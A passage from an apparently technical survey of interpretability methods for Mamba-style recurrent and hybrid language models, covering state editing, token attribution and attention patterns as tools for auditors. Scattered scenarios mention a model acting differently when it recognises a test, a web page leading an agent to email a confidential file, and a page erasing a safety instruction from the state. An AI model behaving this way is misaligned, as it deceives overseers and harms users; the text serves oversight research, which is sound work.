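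When a word was injected into the recurrent state, Nemotron named it in 93 of 99 trials, Mamba-3 in 49 of 101, Mamba-2 in 4 of 99, and Mamba-1 in none. Injecting the word into the residual stream instead worked 6 times for Mamba-3 and never for the other three models. Of Wang and Reid's tests, this one shows the clearest advantage for intervening on the state rather than the residual stream.

Relying on such reports for oversight would be a mistake. The supplied answer already included the claim that there was an injected thought, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could detect one, or how often it would report one when there was none. The lens direction also, by construction, makes the model more likely to output the word, so the models may have named "lightning" for that reason alone, without any ability to inspect their own states. A better test would let the model answer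 freely, include trials without an injection, and ask for a property of the concept instead of its name.

### Saying the concept instead of using it

Correcting a model's reasoning is harder than changing its next word. If an auditor replaces "Einstein" with "Newton" while the model works out the scientist's first name, the answer should change from "Albert" to "Isaac". When Wang and Reid tried this by applying sign-guarded steering to the residual stream and state together, all four recurrent models answered "Newton" instead of "Isaac".

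This was the usual outcome. The table gives results for 90 two-hop questions, where the model has to work out an unstated concept before it can answer:

| Model | Right new answer, both edited | Edited concept itself, both edited | Right new answer, state only | Edited concept itself, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 4 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| Mamba-2 | 6 | 37 | 2 | 10 |
| Mamba-3 | 0 | 74 | 16 | 14 |
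| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 1 | 73 | 5 | 31 |

These few successes include some that needed no edit, because each Mamba model already gave the requested answer to one question. Mamba-1's state-only figures may be too low, though, because the researchers edited the state in only 12 of the 33 middle layers for this test. Pythia behaved similarly, with 2 right answers and 72 repetitions of the concept, so the problem isn't specific to recurrence.

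With both the residual stream and the state edited, coordinate exchange produced the right new answer 6 times in Mamba-1, 7 in Mamba-2, 6 in Mamba-3 and 15 in Nemotron. Most of its failures left the model's first word unchanged, so this gentler method usually had too little effect. The stronger method failed differently, by putting the concept straight into the output.

On Mamba-3, sign-guarded steering of the state alone produced the right answer 16 times, but steering both the state and the residual stream produced it 0 times. In one trial, the researchers replaced "elephant" with "snake", which made "tongue" the right answer. The model answered "tongue" when they edited only the state and "snake" when they also edited the residual stream.

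Editing only the residual stream also succeeded 0 times on Mamba-3, so the residual edit most likely overwhelmed the effect of the state edit. But the interference depends on the method. Without the absolute value, editing the state gave 12 right answers, editing the residual stream 3, and editing both 14. Wang and Reid don't claim to know the mechanism in either case.

Part of the failure comes from the models' limited ability. Before any edits, the three Mamba models answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 questions correctly, and a model that can't answer a question about Einstein may not be able to answer it about Newton. Editing can work much better on questions the model is able to answer. In a separately scored version of the test, editing Mamba-3's state without the absolute value redirected 22 of 84 answers, including 14 of the 29 that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

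Larger models also did better, but with edits to the residual stream. In Nemotron, edits without the absolute value produced 31 right answers out of 90 when applied to the residual stream, none when applied to the state, and 31 when applied to both. Wang and Reid had earlier got 47 out of 90 from Qwen3.6-27B in the same way. Researchers can therefore change an intermediate step, but so far no method does it reliably, and a method that works well on one model's state can fail completely on another's.

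A related test asked for a fact about a concept named in the prompt. After an edit from "France" to "Canada", for example, the model should give Ottawa as the capital. State-only steering with the absolute value produced 3 correct answers out of 192 in Mamba-1, 2 in Mamba-2, 10 in Mamba-3 and 12 in Nemotron. The prompt still contains the word "France", which may explain some of the failures, especially in Nemotron, whose attention layers can retrieve the original word from the cache.

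### Choosing a write that promotes a word

The lens directions are averages over many passages. Young instead used the formula for the effect of a single write to choose a direction that should raise a given word's score. Young wrote this direction into one head's Gated DeltaNet state in the small Qwen3.5 model at three consecutive tokens, at three times the strength of the model's own writes. Young counted an edit as successful if the word appeared within the next 20 tokens.

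In 300 trials with words that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the success rate rose from 33.3% to 100%. Young also tried frequent words, rare words and words related to the topic. Across all 1,200 trials, the rate rose from 8.3% to 25.0%.

Those two pairs of figures imply that the edit never made a word from the other three groups appear, even though it improved the word's rank in 77.4% of all trials. The 300 mid-ranked trials had 100 successes before the edit and 300 after it, which are 8.3% and 25.0% of all 1,200 trials and so account for every success.

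The rates for mid-ranked words are also suspiciously neat, at one third without the edit, two thirds at half strength, and 100% at full strength. This could be because the 300 trials contain only a few different words, each of which either always appears or never does. If so, the experiment has far fewer than 300 independent cases. Doubling the strength lowered the overall success rate to 16.7%.

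Young got a broader change in style from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 by amplifying the components that were most active at sentence boundaries. Doing this throughout generation reduced the average number of line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens. Amplifying random components didn't have this effect. A similar attempt to change the number of capitalised words, using a different layer, failed because the components there hardly distinguished proper nouns from other words.

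In Mamba-2, the word-promoting edit had no effect in 3,600 trials. Young attributes this to the formula, which also failed to predict the effects of writes in that model. Wang and Reid steered a larger Mamba-2 through its state in 77% of their trials, so Young's result isn't evidence that Mamba-2's state can't be steered. Edits that rely on the details of one update rule may need new mathematics for each architecture.

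Paulo and colleagues added steering vectors to the states of Mamba and RWKV in 2024, and the RWKV version they used stores its state as matrices, as in Young's later work. Young's steering intervention was therefore not the first on the stored state of a recurrent or hybrid model, though it was as far as Young knew. Young adds a way to calculate an edit that has the same shape as the model's own write and targets a particular word.

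### Scaling a "bottleneck" layer

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses "bottleneck" to mean a part of the network that holds back performance. In the bottleneck argument for auditing, the word instead means that the state is the only route from past tokens to future ones. A state can be that route whether or not any layer is performing badly.

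The researchers located their bottleneck in layer 20 of the 24-layer Mamba-130M. They looked there for activations that varied strongly with the input, set each to zero in turn, and measured how far next-word accuracy fell. They then multiplied the 435 most important activations by 5 and another 155 by 2. With settings chosen separately for each model, this kind of scaling raised scores by 8.27% on average across seven models and six benchmarks.

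The intervention is less targeted than its name suggests, since 590 activations make up 77% of the layer's width. The results are also hard to reconcile. The researchers report Mamba's largest gain, 17.5%, on an instruction-following benchmark, but their table of control experiments lists 72.5% accuracy on that benchmark both with and without steering. In that table, scaling other layers or randomly chosen activations reduced accuracy. The controls therefore show that the choice of layer affects how much scaling reduces accuracy, but they don't confirm the gain.

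The average gain, if real, is in capability. The method does not select activations for the concept or behaviour they represent, so it gives an overseer no way to make a model more honest or less likely to resist changes.

### What an overseer can correct

An auditor who finds "test" in a model's state might replace it with "real" and run the model again to see how it would act if it treated the situation as real. The evidence from two-hop questions suggests that this edit might make the model more likely to write "real" without otherwise changing its behaviour. Good behaviour after the edit would therefore be weak evidence of how the model would behave in deployment.

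The auditor therefore needs to check for consequences of the concept, not the word itself. Without the edit, a model that recognises a test might mention that its actions have no lasting effect. If the edit works, those remarks should stop, and the model should treat the effects as real. Random edits of the same size would show whether the change comes from the concept or from general disruption.

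Even a successful edit may create a state that no real conversation would produce. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) notes that adding steering vectors to a transformer's cached values results in a cache that no text could have generated. A model may respond differently to such a cache, or to an edited recurrent state, than it would to a real situation.

Copying a state from another real prompt can reduce this risk. Zeng, Feng and Chen did this when they redirected Qwen3.5's dictionary lookup, and their edit altered a step in the model's computation. But their two prompts differed only in the query. An auditor would need two prompts that differ only in whether the model believes it is being tested, which are much harder to construct.

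For now, state edits are better suited to experiments than to safety controls. They can make a chosen word likely, and sometimes change a style or tendency, but an operator can't yet rely on them to replace a bad intention with a good one. A monitor that checks only for the chosen word would miss this failure, because the word can appear while the rest of the computation is unchanged.

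## Tracing the state's contents to past tokens

An investigator who can read and even edit a state still doesn't know which past tokens its contents came from, so they can't yet tell, for example, which of a hundred web pages led an agent to email a confidential file. If they can rerun the model on the logged text, they can use simple arithmetic to calculate exactly how much each token contributed to the state of a single recurrent layer. Across a whole model, these calculations are approximate, and even correct ones can miss the token that caused the behavior.

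### The state as a sum of shares

Take a single number in a Mamba state and follow it over three tokens, which write 2, 1 and −1. The gate is 0.5 at the second token and 0.9 at the third. The state starts at 2, becomes 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, and ends at 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. We can also work out how much of each write is left at the end:

| Token | Write | Later gates | Share of the final state |
|---|---|---|---|
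| 1 | 2 | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −1 | none | −1 |

The shares add up to 0.8. This works for any number of tokens, because each gate multiplies everything already in the state:

sₜ = (Aₜ … A₂) B₁x₁ + (Aₜ … A₃) B₂x₂ + … + Bₜxₜ

A token's share of the state is therefore its write multiplied by all later gates.

The state alone doesn't determine each token's share. If the first two tokens write nothing and the third writes 0.8, the state is again 0.8. A trained decoder can only estimate the text that produced a whole state, and it is least reliable on names and figures.

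To calculate the shares, the investigator needs the gates and writes from every token. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1, the step sizes, inputs, B and C of one layer come to 10,272 numbers per token, so all 64 layers produce about 657,000. That is four times as many as Pythia-2.8B caches per token. Keeping the text and running it through the same weights again takes far less storage and gives the same numbers apart from rounding. Both the stored numbers and the text grow with the conversation, so the state's fixed size doesn't help with attribution.

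### Implicit attention

The sum above describes the state. To find out what a token contributes to the layer's output, we also have to include the read. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, did this for Mamba and obtained one weight for each pair of tokens:

αₜⱼ = Cₜ (Aₜ … Aⱼ₊₁) Bⱼ

The output yₜ is then the sum of the inputs xⱼ, each multiplied by its weight αₜⱼ, the same form as the output of an attention head. The weights for all pairs make up an implicit attention matrix, in which Cₜ acts as the query and Bⱼ as the key. Unlike ordinary attention weights, these can be negative and needn't add up to one. The weight between two tokens also depends, through the gates, on every token between them.

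Mamba-1 has one of these matrices for each channel, so the 2.8-billion-parameter model, with 5,120 channels in each of 64 layers, has 327,680. By comparison, Pythia-2.8B has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, or 1,024 attention patterns. All channels in a Mamba-1 layer use the same B and C and differ only in their gates and step sizes, which limits how much their matrices vary. Mamba-2 uses one gate for each group of channels, so each group has a single matrix. With the published default of 64 channels per group, the 2.7-billion-parameter version has 5,120 matrices.

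Ali and colleagues averaged the 327,680 matrices over the channels of each layer because there were too many to inspect by hand. They combined the layers in two ways. Attention rollout adds each token's direct path through the residual stream and multiplies the layers' matrices together. Mamba-Attribution does the same after weighting each matrix by the gradient of the answer under study, which highlights the tokens relevant to that answer. Averaging can hide a token's influence, since a weight of 1 in one channel and −1 in another cancel out.

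They tested the results on small image classifiers by blacking out parts of each picture. If an explanation is good, accuracy should collapse when the most relevant parts go first and hold up when the least relevant go first. The table gives the average accuracy in percent as the blacked-out area grows:

| Explanation | Mamba, most relevant first | Transformer, most relevant first | Mamba, least relevant first | Transformer, least relevant first |
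|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 17.3 | 20.7 | 34.0 | 40.8 |
| Attention rollout | 18.8 | 20.6 | 41.9 | 43.5 |
| Gradient-weighted attribution | 16.6 | 15.4 | 39.6 | 48.1 |

The Mamba model has the lower accuracy in five of the six comparisons, whichever parts of the image are removed first. Ali and colleagues suggest that it may be more sensitive to black patches, and they warn against using the table to decide which architecture is more explainable. But the order of removal makes a large difference to accuracy, which shows that the implicit weights carry information about which parts of the image Mamba uses.

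### The rest of the layer

The recurrence is only one part of a Mamba layer. The input first passes through the short convolution and a nonlinear activation function called SiLU. After the recurrence, an output gate, which is separate from the gate that fades the state, multiplies each channel by a factor computed from the current token. A token with a large weight in the recurrence may contribute nothing to the layer's output if the output gate is closed.

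Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extended the matrix to include the convolution, activation and output gate. They wrote the convolution as a matrix with shifted copies of the filter in its rows, and treated the other two as multipliers calculated for each token. Multiplying all these matrices together gives one table of weights for the whole layer. They derived similar tables for Mamba-2, RWKV and Griffin, a Google architecture, and report better explanations of Mamba than with the original version, for both images and text.

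The multipliers in such a table are correct for the text the model read, but different text would change them as well as the inputs.

### Passing relevance back from the output

Relevance propagation avoids the matrices by working backward from the model's answer. It divides the answer's score among the activations that produced it, then divides each portion the same way until it reaches the input words. At every step, the portions must add up to the amount being divided, a rule called conservation.

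Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapted the method to Mamba. Their starting point was to multiply each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it. This breaks conservation wherever a layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose a layer computes y = x × x and the input is 3. The output is 9, but the gradient is 6, so gradient times input gives 18 and the relevance has doubled. They found three places in Mamba where the sum goes wrong, and changed the calculation at each:

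1. In the SiLU activation, which multiplies the input by a factor that depends on it, they hold that factor constant.
2. In the recurrence, they hold A, B and C constant at the values they had during the run.
3. At the output gate, they halve the relevance that flows back.

When A, B and C are constant, the method divides a state among past tokens exactly as the unrolled sum does. In the three-token example, it splits the final relevance of 0.8 into 0.9, 0.9 and −1, one value for each token.

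To test the explanations, the researchers removed words from the input, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured how far the score for the model's answer fell. The table gives the difference between the two orders for models fine-tuned from the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba. Higher is better, and zero is no better than chance:

| Method | Film reviews | Medical biographies |
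|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.007 | −0.037 |
| Gradient times input | −0.043 | −1.434 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 |
| Attention rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.341 | 5.326 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 |

MambaLRP clearly did best, though Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had to write their own language-model versions of the two attention methods because the original code covered only images. MambaLRP also took only 0.43 seconds per biography on the smallest Mamba, compared with 22.8 seconds for Integrated Gradients, which runs the model many times.

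Holding A, B and C constant matters most. Dropping that rule on the 130-million-parameter model cut the score on film reviews from 1.978 to 0.577. Dropping the rule for the output gate lowered it only to 1.721, and dropping the one for SiLU only to 1.943. This is a little surprising, because tokens do affect the output by changing the gates, and the rule ignores that effect. The rule probably helps because gradients through the gates are very noisy. Also, removing words from a film review seldom tests whether some token made the model forget an earlier one.

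In one MambaLRP example, a Mamba model had to find a passkey, 6300, hidden in a long text of irrelevant sentences. It answered correctly, but MambaLRP traced part of the answer to one of the irrelevant sentences, "Pass the key to room 6300". An investigator who checked only the answer would have missed this. That sentence happened to contain the right number, but a planted sentence with a wrong number could mislead a model in the same way.

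The researchers also used the method to audit how Mamba-130M classifies biographies. In the biographies it classified as those of nurses, gendered words made up 5.8% of the five most relevant words in each biography, compared with 24% in earlier results for GPT-2. Unlike the lens readings of a state, this audit links particular words in the input to a particular decision.

### Splitting a layer's output by token

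MambaLRP returns one number per input word and doesn't show what happened in between. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, broke the layers down individually. For each pair of tokens, their method calculates the vector that the earlier token contributes to the layer's output at the later one:

1. Follow the earlier token's input through each position of the convolution that it reaches.
2. Apply the SiLU activation to each of these pieces separately.
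3. Multiply the pieces by the unrolled weights of the recurrence.
4. Apply the output gate and the layer's final projection.

The length of the resulting vector is the token's score. Because the method adds the channels as vectors, it produces one table per layer instead of 5,120.

The second step is an approximation, because SiLU of a sum isn't the sum of the SiLUs. For example, SiLU(2) is about 1.76, while SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is about 1.46. In a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, the average error rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. Pitorro and Treviso then trained the model further with this activation removed, which brought the error to zero. Translation quality was almost the same without the activation (83.3 on a standard scale) as with it (83.4). A developer could therefore make a recurrent model easier to trace with little loss of quality, at least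 on this task and at this size.

Their first test used small models trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens. The correct source of each output token is known, so the researchers could check whether each method found it. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Method | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | not available |
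| LaTIM, vector length | 0.41 | 0.86 |

LaTIM did very well on Mamba-2 but much worse on Mamba-1, where it ranked many wrong tokens highly. MambaLRP came last in this comparison, although it had outperformed the other methods by a wide margin in its own tests, so the ranking of methods depends heavily on the test.

The same pattern appears in translation, where the researchers compared each method's links between German and English words with links made by people. For the 370-million-parameter Mamba-1, LaTIM had an error rate of 0.44 at its best layer, and implicit attention had 0.85. But a version of LaTIM that combines all layers had an error rate of 0.69, while MambaLRP, which also covers the whole model, had 0.47. An investigator looking into an unexpected action has no human-made links with which to identify the best layer, so the whole-model figures are the relevant ones.

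Both tests also assume that the model relies on the same parts of the input as a person would. If a model translates a word correctly by relying on the words around it, an accurate explanation would score badly.

LaTIM is more informative than implicit attention when the model makes a mistake. In one example, a text paired "itchy-obligation" with the number 5661907 and "determined-consignment" with 4612365. When asked for the number for "itchy-obligation", a Mamba-2 model gave the other one. LaTIM highlighted both numbers, which suggests the model had found both and picked the wrong one. Implicit attention instead highlighted words such as "determined" and "mentioned". Such mix-ups were common, since the model's accuracy fell from 100% with one number in the text to 58% with two and 33% with four.

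### How far a token's influence could reach

The methods so far explain one output. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, instead measured how much a token could affect everything after it. Their Influence Score comes from control theory, which studies how inputs steer a system. They had first proposed it for image models in *X-VMamba* (2025). For the token at position k, the score adds up the sizes of its weights on its own output and on all later outputs:

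score(k) = |Cₖ Bₖ| + |Cₖ₊₁ Aₖ₊₁ Bₖ| + |Cₖ₊₂ Aₖ₊₂ Aₖ₊₁ Bₖ| + …

(This uses the notation above. Their own formula applies one fewer gate to each later term.) Adding up sizes keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling, but it also makes the score closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of the actual effect. Early tokens also tend to score higher simply because they have more later outputs to add up.

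Mabrok and Zafari calculated the score for three Mamba models. It was 6 to 11 times higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third, and higher in the larger models. They didn't test whether removing high-scoring tokens changes the output more than removing low-scoring ones, so there is no evidence yet that the score identifies important tokens.

The paper's account of its results is also inconsistent. According to the abstract, content words outrank function words in only one model, but the results section reports this for all three. The paper concludes that tokens at the end of the text have the most influence, yet it also reports that prompt tokens score higher than the generated tokens that follow them. The printed algorithm also leaves the step size Δ out of the write, so a token that writes twenty times as strongly as another doesn't score higher for it. An investigator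 shouldn't rely on this score without better tests.

### A share is not the effect of removing a token

An investigator usually wants to know what would have happened without a certain page. Calculating each token's share of the state doesn't show this, because tokens set the gates as well as what is written to the state.

Ali and colleagues describe a one-number layer in which a token can have no share of the state and still affect it. The layer counts how many ones in a row it has just read. Both the gate and the write equal the current token, so a one keeps the count and adds 1, while a zero resets it to zero. After the layer reads 1, 1, 0, 1, the state is 1. The last token has a share of 1 and the other three have shares of zero. Yet deleting the zero would raise the state from 1 to 3, because the layer would then read 1, 1, 1.

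The same could happen with a safety instruction. Suppose the system prompt forbids sending files to outsiders, and a later web page drives the gates close to zero. The instruction disappears from the state, but the page gets no share for removing it. An investigator can still catch this by tracking the instruction's share from token to token during the replay to find where it collapses, but only if they know in advance which instruction to track.

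In delta-rule layers such as Gated DeltaNet, a token's share can even have the wrong sign. In the earlier example, the matrix returned 10 for a key, and a new token with the value 4 changed this to 6.5. The unrolled sum attributes 4.5 of the 6.5 to the old content and 2 to the new token. Without the new token, the matrix would still return 10, so the token lowered the result by 3.5 even though its share is +2. Its write added 2 but also reduced the old content's contribution from 10 to 4.5, through fading and partial erasure.

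The breakdown is still exact for these layers. Each old write passes through all the later fading and erasing steps, and the final query turns what remains into one weight per head for each pair of tokens. But the published tests don't show how useful these weights are. Pitorro and Treviso expect their method to extend to DeltaNet but tested it only on Mamba, and MambaLRP's experiments also used only Mamba models. Alibaba's and Moonshot's large hybrids use delta-rule layers, so this gap affects many of the models people use. Even for Mamba, *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) found few thorough studies of explanation methods.

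Contributions from different tokens can also cancel. In the three-token example, the contributions are 0.9, 0.9 and −1, which are 112.5%, 112.5% and −125% of the final state of 0.8. No reasonable summary would call one token "responsible" for that state. A report that lists only positive contributions omits the largest one in magnitude, and one that sums contributions over a whole page may hide a strong positive and a strong negative contribution that cancel.

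### When exact weights choose the wrong tokens

A group at NVIDIA found that the exact weights can be a poor guide to importance. Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*, wanted to speed up a 12-billion-parameter hybrid model that answers questions about videos, by discarding about three quarters of the video tokens as they pass through the layers. They needed a score to decide which tokens to keep. In the Mamba layers, they tried the size of the exact weight between each video token and the words of the question, and then the same weight with the gates left out. The unmodified model averaged 61.97 on three benchmarks:

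| Where the model discards tokens | Exact weight | Weight without gates |
|---|---|---|
| All attention layers and some Mamba layers | 53.88 | 61.47 |
| All layers | 60.59 | 61.98 |

The first row gives the version with the largest loss. In some layers, the gates had reduced the weights of early video tokens to nearly zero regardless of their relevance to the question, so selecting tokens by exact weight discarded them.

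The exact weight is still correct, but it measures only how much a token contributes to one layer's output at that moment. Discarding a token also removes it from every later layer, including attention layers that could still have used it. A tiny share in one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use the token.

Checking one layer is also risky because a token's importance can vary between layers. Jiang and colleagues ranked the video tokens by importance at each layer and found that the order often changed considerably from one layer to the next. A transformer's rankings also changed in its early layers but settled after about a third of its depth, while the hybrid's stayed unstable.

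### Mixed inputs in the deeper layers

Each of these shares is assigned to a position in the text, but above the first layer, the vector at each position already includes information from earlier positions, as it does in an attention cache. A large share for position 57 may therefore be due to a word at position 12. Rollout and relevance propagation try to correct for this by tracing contributions down through every layer, but their errors can build up from layer to layer.

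Transformers have the same problem, because their attention layers also mix tokens. The NVIDIA group's results suggest that the problem may be worse in hybrids. They ran each model on a full video and picked the most important tokens at a given layer. Then they ran the model again with only those tokens and measured the angle between the two versions of each token's vector. The angle should be small if the kept tokens had absorbed little from the others. In one setting with 256 video frames, the angle was 45.2° for the hybrid and 22.2° for a transformer, and the gap grew with depth and video length. The two models also differ in size and original training, so recurrence may not be the only cause.

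Several of the other difficulties apply to transformers as well. Removing a token from a transformer changes the queries and keys of later tokens, so an attention weight isn't the effect of removal either. Attention weights are always positive, but the values they multiply can be positive or negative, so contributions can still cancel. (Whether attention weights are faithful explanations at all is a long-running dispute.)

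Some problems occur only in recurrent layers or are much more serious there. A transformer computes its attention weights from queries and keys, with no chain of gates between two positions, so a token between them can't erase the earlier entry. It also has far fewer attention patterns to inspect than Mamba-1, and its standard design has no convolution that blends neighbouring tokens before the weights apply.

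### Giving the gates a share

If tokens matter partly because they set the gates, the obvious remedy is to give the gates their own share of the attribution. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) does this for VMamba, an image model built on Mamba. The method explains the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on a reference input, such as an image of random noise.

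For example, suppose that on the reference input a gate of 1 multiplies a state of 2, so 2 carries over to the next step. On the actual input, the gate is 0.5 and the state is 6, so 3 carries over, which is 1 more than on the reference input. Lowering the gate alone would have changed the result by −1, and raising the state alone would have changed it by +4. These changes add up to +3, but the actual change is +1, so the interaction accounts for the difference of −2. MambaLIFT divides the interaction equally, which gives the gate a share of −2 and the state a share of +3. It can then pass the gate's share back to the part of the input that set the gate.

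MambaLIFT's explanations were more faithful than MambaLRP's in tests that replaced parts of the image with an average colour, but about equally faithful in tests that blurred those parts instead.

Dividing the interaction equally is a convention, and a different reference would give different shares. Random noise is a plausible blank reference for an image, but text has no obvious equivalent. Kakati and Puhan also found that shares that add up exactly don't predict the effect of changing part of the model's computation. They state that their decomposition accounts for a difference in output but doesn't establish cause.

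To find out which page caused the model to email the file, an investigator has to delete one page from the log, run the rest through the model, and see how the probability of sending the file changes. Testing a hundred pages this way takes a hundred runs, and the shares can help decide which pages to try first. If two pages contain the same instruction, deleting either one may change nothing, so the investigator also has to try deleting pages together.

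## What attention patterns reveal and what can replace them

In a transformer, attention patterns can help an investigator choose which pages to delete first. The more useful they are for this choice, the more the investigator loses when a recurrent model doesn't have them.

### A ready record of possible sources

If an attention head gives page 40 almost no weight while the model writes the stranger's address, that head takes almost nothing directly from page 40 at that moment. A large weight shows only that information could have come from there. The model computes these weights as it runs, so they require no extra calculation, unlike implicit attention.

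Jin, Dong and Li (2026) point out in *RIFT* that fused attention kernels, fast routines that merge several steps of the calculation, don't return the attention weights. To get them, an investigator may have to rerun the logged text with slower code, much as they would rerun a recurrent model to get its gates.

Induction heads show how useful these patterns can be. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them by what they do: they attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and they make the model more likely to output it. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, an induction head at the second "Aunt" gives a large weight to "Sally". The pattern is easy to recognise, but it is odd at first sight, because the head finds "Sally" by searching for "Aunt". The explanation involves two heads:

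1. At "Sally", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and copies information about "Aunt" to Sally's position.
2. At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer searches for a position with that information, finds "Sally" and copies it to the output.

An attention pattern alone can't prove that a model relies on induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) scored every head by how closely its attention matched the induction pattern, then disabled the top 1% and 3%. The tests confirmed that large models need these heads to learn a task from examples in the prompt. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studied models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. It also labelled heads by where they attend, then tested each head's role by replacing its output with an average.

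### The dispute of 2019

Doubts about attention weights as evidence are older than today's language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied models in which a recurrent network (an LSTM reading the text in both directions) processed the words and a single attention layer combined the results. The tasks included rating film reviews, recognising diabetes from hospital notes and answering questions. They ran two tests on the weights:

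1. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text and measured the median change in the prediction.
2. They searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering.

Both tests often left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the altered ones highlighted "was", yet the model gave the same score. For medical notes that indicated diabetes, however, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

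Jain and Wallace also compared the attention weights with gradients, another measure of each word's importance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the average correlation across tasks ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with a recurrent network, and from 0.48 to 0.84 with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. They suspect the correlation was lower with the recurrent network because it mixed information from different words before the attention layer weighted them. The recurrent layers in today's hybrids also mix words in this way.

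Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* with experiments on the same kind of LSTM. They first showed that some of the tasks barely need attention. When they fixed all attention weights to be equal, the score on one news task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights on that task couldn't reveal much. The score on the diabetes task fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

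Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights one text at a time in a finished model, so no trained model had produced the altered weights. They trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. This worked, but the weights couldn't differ as much as in the earlier experiment without changing the predictions.

Their last test gave fixed weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. If weights carry real information about which words matter, they should help this model too. The table gives its F1 score, where 1 is perfect:

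| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews, single sentences | Film reviews, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were clearly better than the alternatives on diabetes and full-length reviews, and those from the model trained to produce different weights matched them only on anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. They accept that very different weights can support the same prediction and find the correlation results convincing, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither paper tested a model with many layers of attention.

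### Attention weights in large language models

Large language models have hundreds of attention heads, and many of their largest attention weights carry almost no information. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models, whatever that token is. A head's weights must add up to one, even when the head has nothing to contribute. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains that such a head can put its weight on a token whose value is close to zero, which leaves the output almost unchanged. For example, if a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a value of 0 and a weight of 0.1 on a value of 5, its output is 0.5, all of which comes from the smaller weight.

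Measures that use more than the raw attention weight can correct for this. *Contribution Weights* (2026) tested one such measure and found it more reliable than raw attention at predicting which tokens a model could lose without harm.

Attention can also look the same whether or not a model follows an instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a model that was told not to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the average attention weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when it didn't. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. A monitor couldn't have predicted disobedience from these figures, though averaging over all heads could hide a few that behaved differently.

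Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly raised attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% to see whether models would make better use of earlier text. The change had no effect on GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama, and its mixed effects on a third model cancelled out. They conclude that average attention describes what a model does but doesn't determine it. However, they confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back, but looked for improvements at distances of 40 to 90. They also changed every head at once, so we can infer little about any particular head from the result.

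Jin and colleagues provide the most useful evidence for an investigator, because they compared attention patterns with the effects of changing the input. They took 12 tokens from each prompt, replaced them one at a time with random alternatives, and measured how much the model's answer changed. Then they checked whether scores computed from the attention patterns ranked the tokens in the same order. The table gives the range of average rank correlations over nine sets of prompts, using Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models of up to 4 billion parameters:

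| Score | Correlation with the measured effect |
|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Largest weight on the token from the answer position, in any layer | 0.38 to 0.60 |
| RIFT | 0.52 to 0.68 |

RIFT treats the layers as a network of electrical resistors, where a large attention weight means a low resistance. It scores each token by the single route to the answer with the lowest total resistance. Because resistances along a route add up, one very small attention weight is enough to give the whole route a poor score.

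Rollout adds up all the routes from a token to the answer, and earlier tokens have more routes. In a model with 28 layers, the token just before the answer has 28 routes to it, while a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷. Rollout therefore mostly measures how early a token is. Ali and colleagues used rollout on Mamba's implicit attention, where the same bias could arise, although the gates work against it by shrinking early tokens' contributions.

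Two random replacements of the same token agreed only at 0.59 to 0.71, so RIFT came fairly close to being as informative as a real replacement. It was also much faster, scoring a whole prompt in under 4 milliseconds, while replacing every token in turn took 4.4 seconds with one model and 11.4 with another. The prompts had at most 307 tokens and the answers had only one, so we don't know how well this works for an agent that acts after reading a hundred pages. For short texts, though, attention patterns produce a good shortlist of tokens to examine, which an investigator of a purely recurrent model doesn't have.

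### Why a head attends where it does

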